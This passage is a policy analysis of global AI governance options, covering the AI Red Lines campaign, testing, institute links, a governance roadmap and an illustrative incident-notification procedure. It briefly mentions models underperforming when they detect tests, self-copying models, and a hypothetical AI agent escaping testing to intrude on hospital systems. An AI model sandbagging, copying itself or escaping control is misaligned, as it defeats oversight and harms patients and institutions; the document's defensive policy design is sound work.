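The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared on 22 September 2025, during the Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, and over 50 organisations signed it. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain AI behaviours and uses, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Maria Ressa, who announced the call at the UN, and Yoshua Bengio, who signed it, later became the Panel's Co-Chairs.

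With less than a month left, governments have announced no such agreement. The closest are the 22 leaders' declaration on mandatory testing, which has no enforcement, and Trump and Xi's understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which has no published text. The campaign's examples of red lines include AI control of nuclear weapons and lethal autonomous weapons, both outside the UN track's mandate. Other examples, such as models that copy themselves without permission or help to build weapons of mass destruction, fall within it.

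The hardest problem for red lines is measurement. A government can promise to ban models that give serious help with a bioweapon, but someone must then decide how much help is serious and test for it, and a model that detects the test may underperform. Campaigners can reply that governments have agreed to bans before they could check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, established that such weapons are unacceptable, but the Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years afterwards.

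A standing group on frontier risk would be much easier to set up. The Panel may create working groups "as needed" and has already published a brief on loss of control. The members who work on or near frontier risk could watch for new evidence all year and draft briefs when it appears. They could explain what each of several thresholds would allow, though they could not recommend one. However, the group could duplicate much of the *International AI Safety Report* and would compete with it for the same few specialists.

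A link with the safety institutes would give the Panel the experience it lacks in testing models before release. But the institutes see unreleased models under agreements with developers and cannot share everything they learn, so the Panel might end up relying on results it is not allowed to publish. China is also outside the institutes' network, and its officials could object that the Panel was taking its evidence from one side. The Panel could begin with the network's public guidance on testing, and consult the Chinese state academy that wants to pool test tools.

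The NYU Center on International Cooperation has the most complete plan. In a paper funded by Norway, it proposes a single Global AI Governance Roadmap with six annexes. The first, on frontier models, would contain a common testing framework, shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and minimum transparency requirements. The others would cover information integrity, access to infrastructure, AI in public administration, the compatibility of rules, and the roles of existing institutions. Governments would spend six months on scope, a year on content and six months negotiating a text for the Assembly.

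The plan has the Panel defining testing protocols and recommending benchmarks, but the Panel's mandate from governments limits it to existing research and forbids prescriptions. Governments were also supposed to endorse the six annexes in the first six months, but the areas of agreement from Geneva contain no such endorsement.

The plan's main attraction is that developing countries could see computing power and safety in the same text, which makes a bargain possible. Putting everything in one text is also the plan's main weakness, because the second annex would set enforceable expectations for online platforms and elections. The American government and governments that control their media would have strong but quite different reasons to resist that annex, and the dispute could delay the rules on testing for years. If governments adopted separate texts together, they would keep the bargain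 and could more easily save the frontier annex if another one failed.

### An incident notice, step by step

Proposals for incident notification usually endorse the principle without explaining how it would work. The illustrative design below borrows from the nuclear accident convention adopted after Chernobyl, which lets a state mark some of the information it sends as confidential.

Suppose a company in Singapore is testing an AI agent. The agent gets out of the test and into the appointment systems of hospitals in Kenya and Peru. The company discovers this at 9 a.m. on Monday.

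1. The company tells Singapore's national contact point, an office that answers at any hour. A domestic law would have to require this.
2. By nine on Tuesday, Singapore sends a one-page notice to Kenya, Peru and a UN desk. It says when the intrusion began, what kind of system caused it, whether the agent is still active, which network addresses and accounts it used, and whom to call.
3. The desk checks that the notice is complete and forwards a version to every other country's contact point. It does not investigate or assign blame.
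4. Kenya and Peru search their hospitals' records for the listed addresses and report what they find. Other countries run the same search, and one of them may discover a third victim.
5. After 30 days Singapore sends a fuller account of the cause and the repairs. The Panel receives a version it can use in its briefs.

Recipients would not all get the same information.

| Information | Kenya and Peru | All other contact points | The Panel and the public |
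|---|---|---|---|
| Time, type of failure, whether it has stopped | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | After 30 days |
| Addresses and accounts the agent used | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Summary only |
| Names of the hospitals | Each country's own | No | Only if the hospitals agree |
| Company and model | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | After 30 days |
| Software flaw the agent used | If needed to stop the attack | After repair | After repair |
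| Model weights, patient data, instructions for repeating the attack | No | No | No |

The software flaw is the most sensitive item to share, because several of the 193 governments run their own hacking operations and could exploit it before it is fixed. Singapore should therefore tell the software's maker first, and most governments only once a fix is available. Until then, those governments can use the addresses to look for the agent without learning how it got in.

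The military exclusion would cause problems if the desk belonged to the UN track, because a hospital under attack cannot tell whether a company, a criminal or an army is running the agent. The form should record what happened to civilian systems without assigning responsibility. Governments would still not report their own military operations.

The strongest objection is that states will not send notices that embarrass them or expose their companies to lawsuits. A clause saying that a notice admits no fault would help a little. Letting the victim's government send a notice too would help more, because a country that expects another to report has less to gain from silence. The victim may also find out first. In the Hugging Face attack, the victim noticed the intrusion before OpenAI identified its own agents as the source. Neither rule helps when nobody has noticed, as happened for weeks with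 Australia's Medicare portal.

The desk would be cheap for most governments but not for the UN track. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week would take at least five people working 40 hours each, and probably six to allow for holidays and illness. Amandeep Gill's office could spare eight people for the Panel's secretariat. The Assembly would have to find new money or ask an organisation with staff already on call to take on the work.

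Governments could try this out before the review. Singapore and Kenya signed the Finnish and Norwegian declaration, which asks states to share reports of serious incidents. Its signatories could agree on a form, name contact points and hold an exercise before May 2027, then ask the New York meeting to recommend the form to everyone. The United States has not signed, so most frontier developers would be outside the trial unless companies could file a version of the form themselves.
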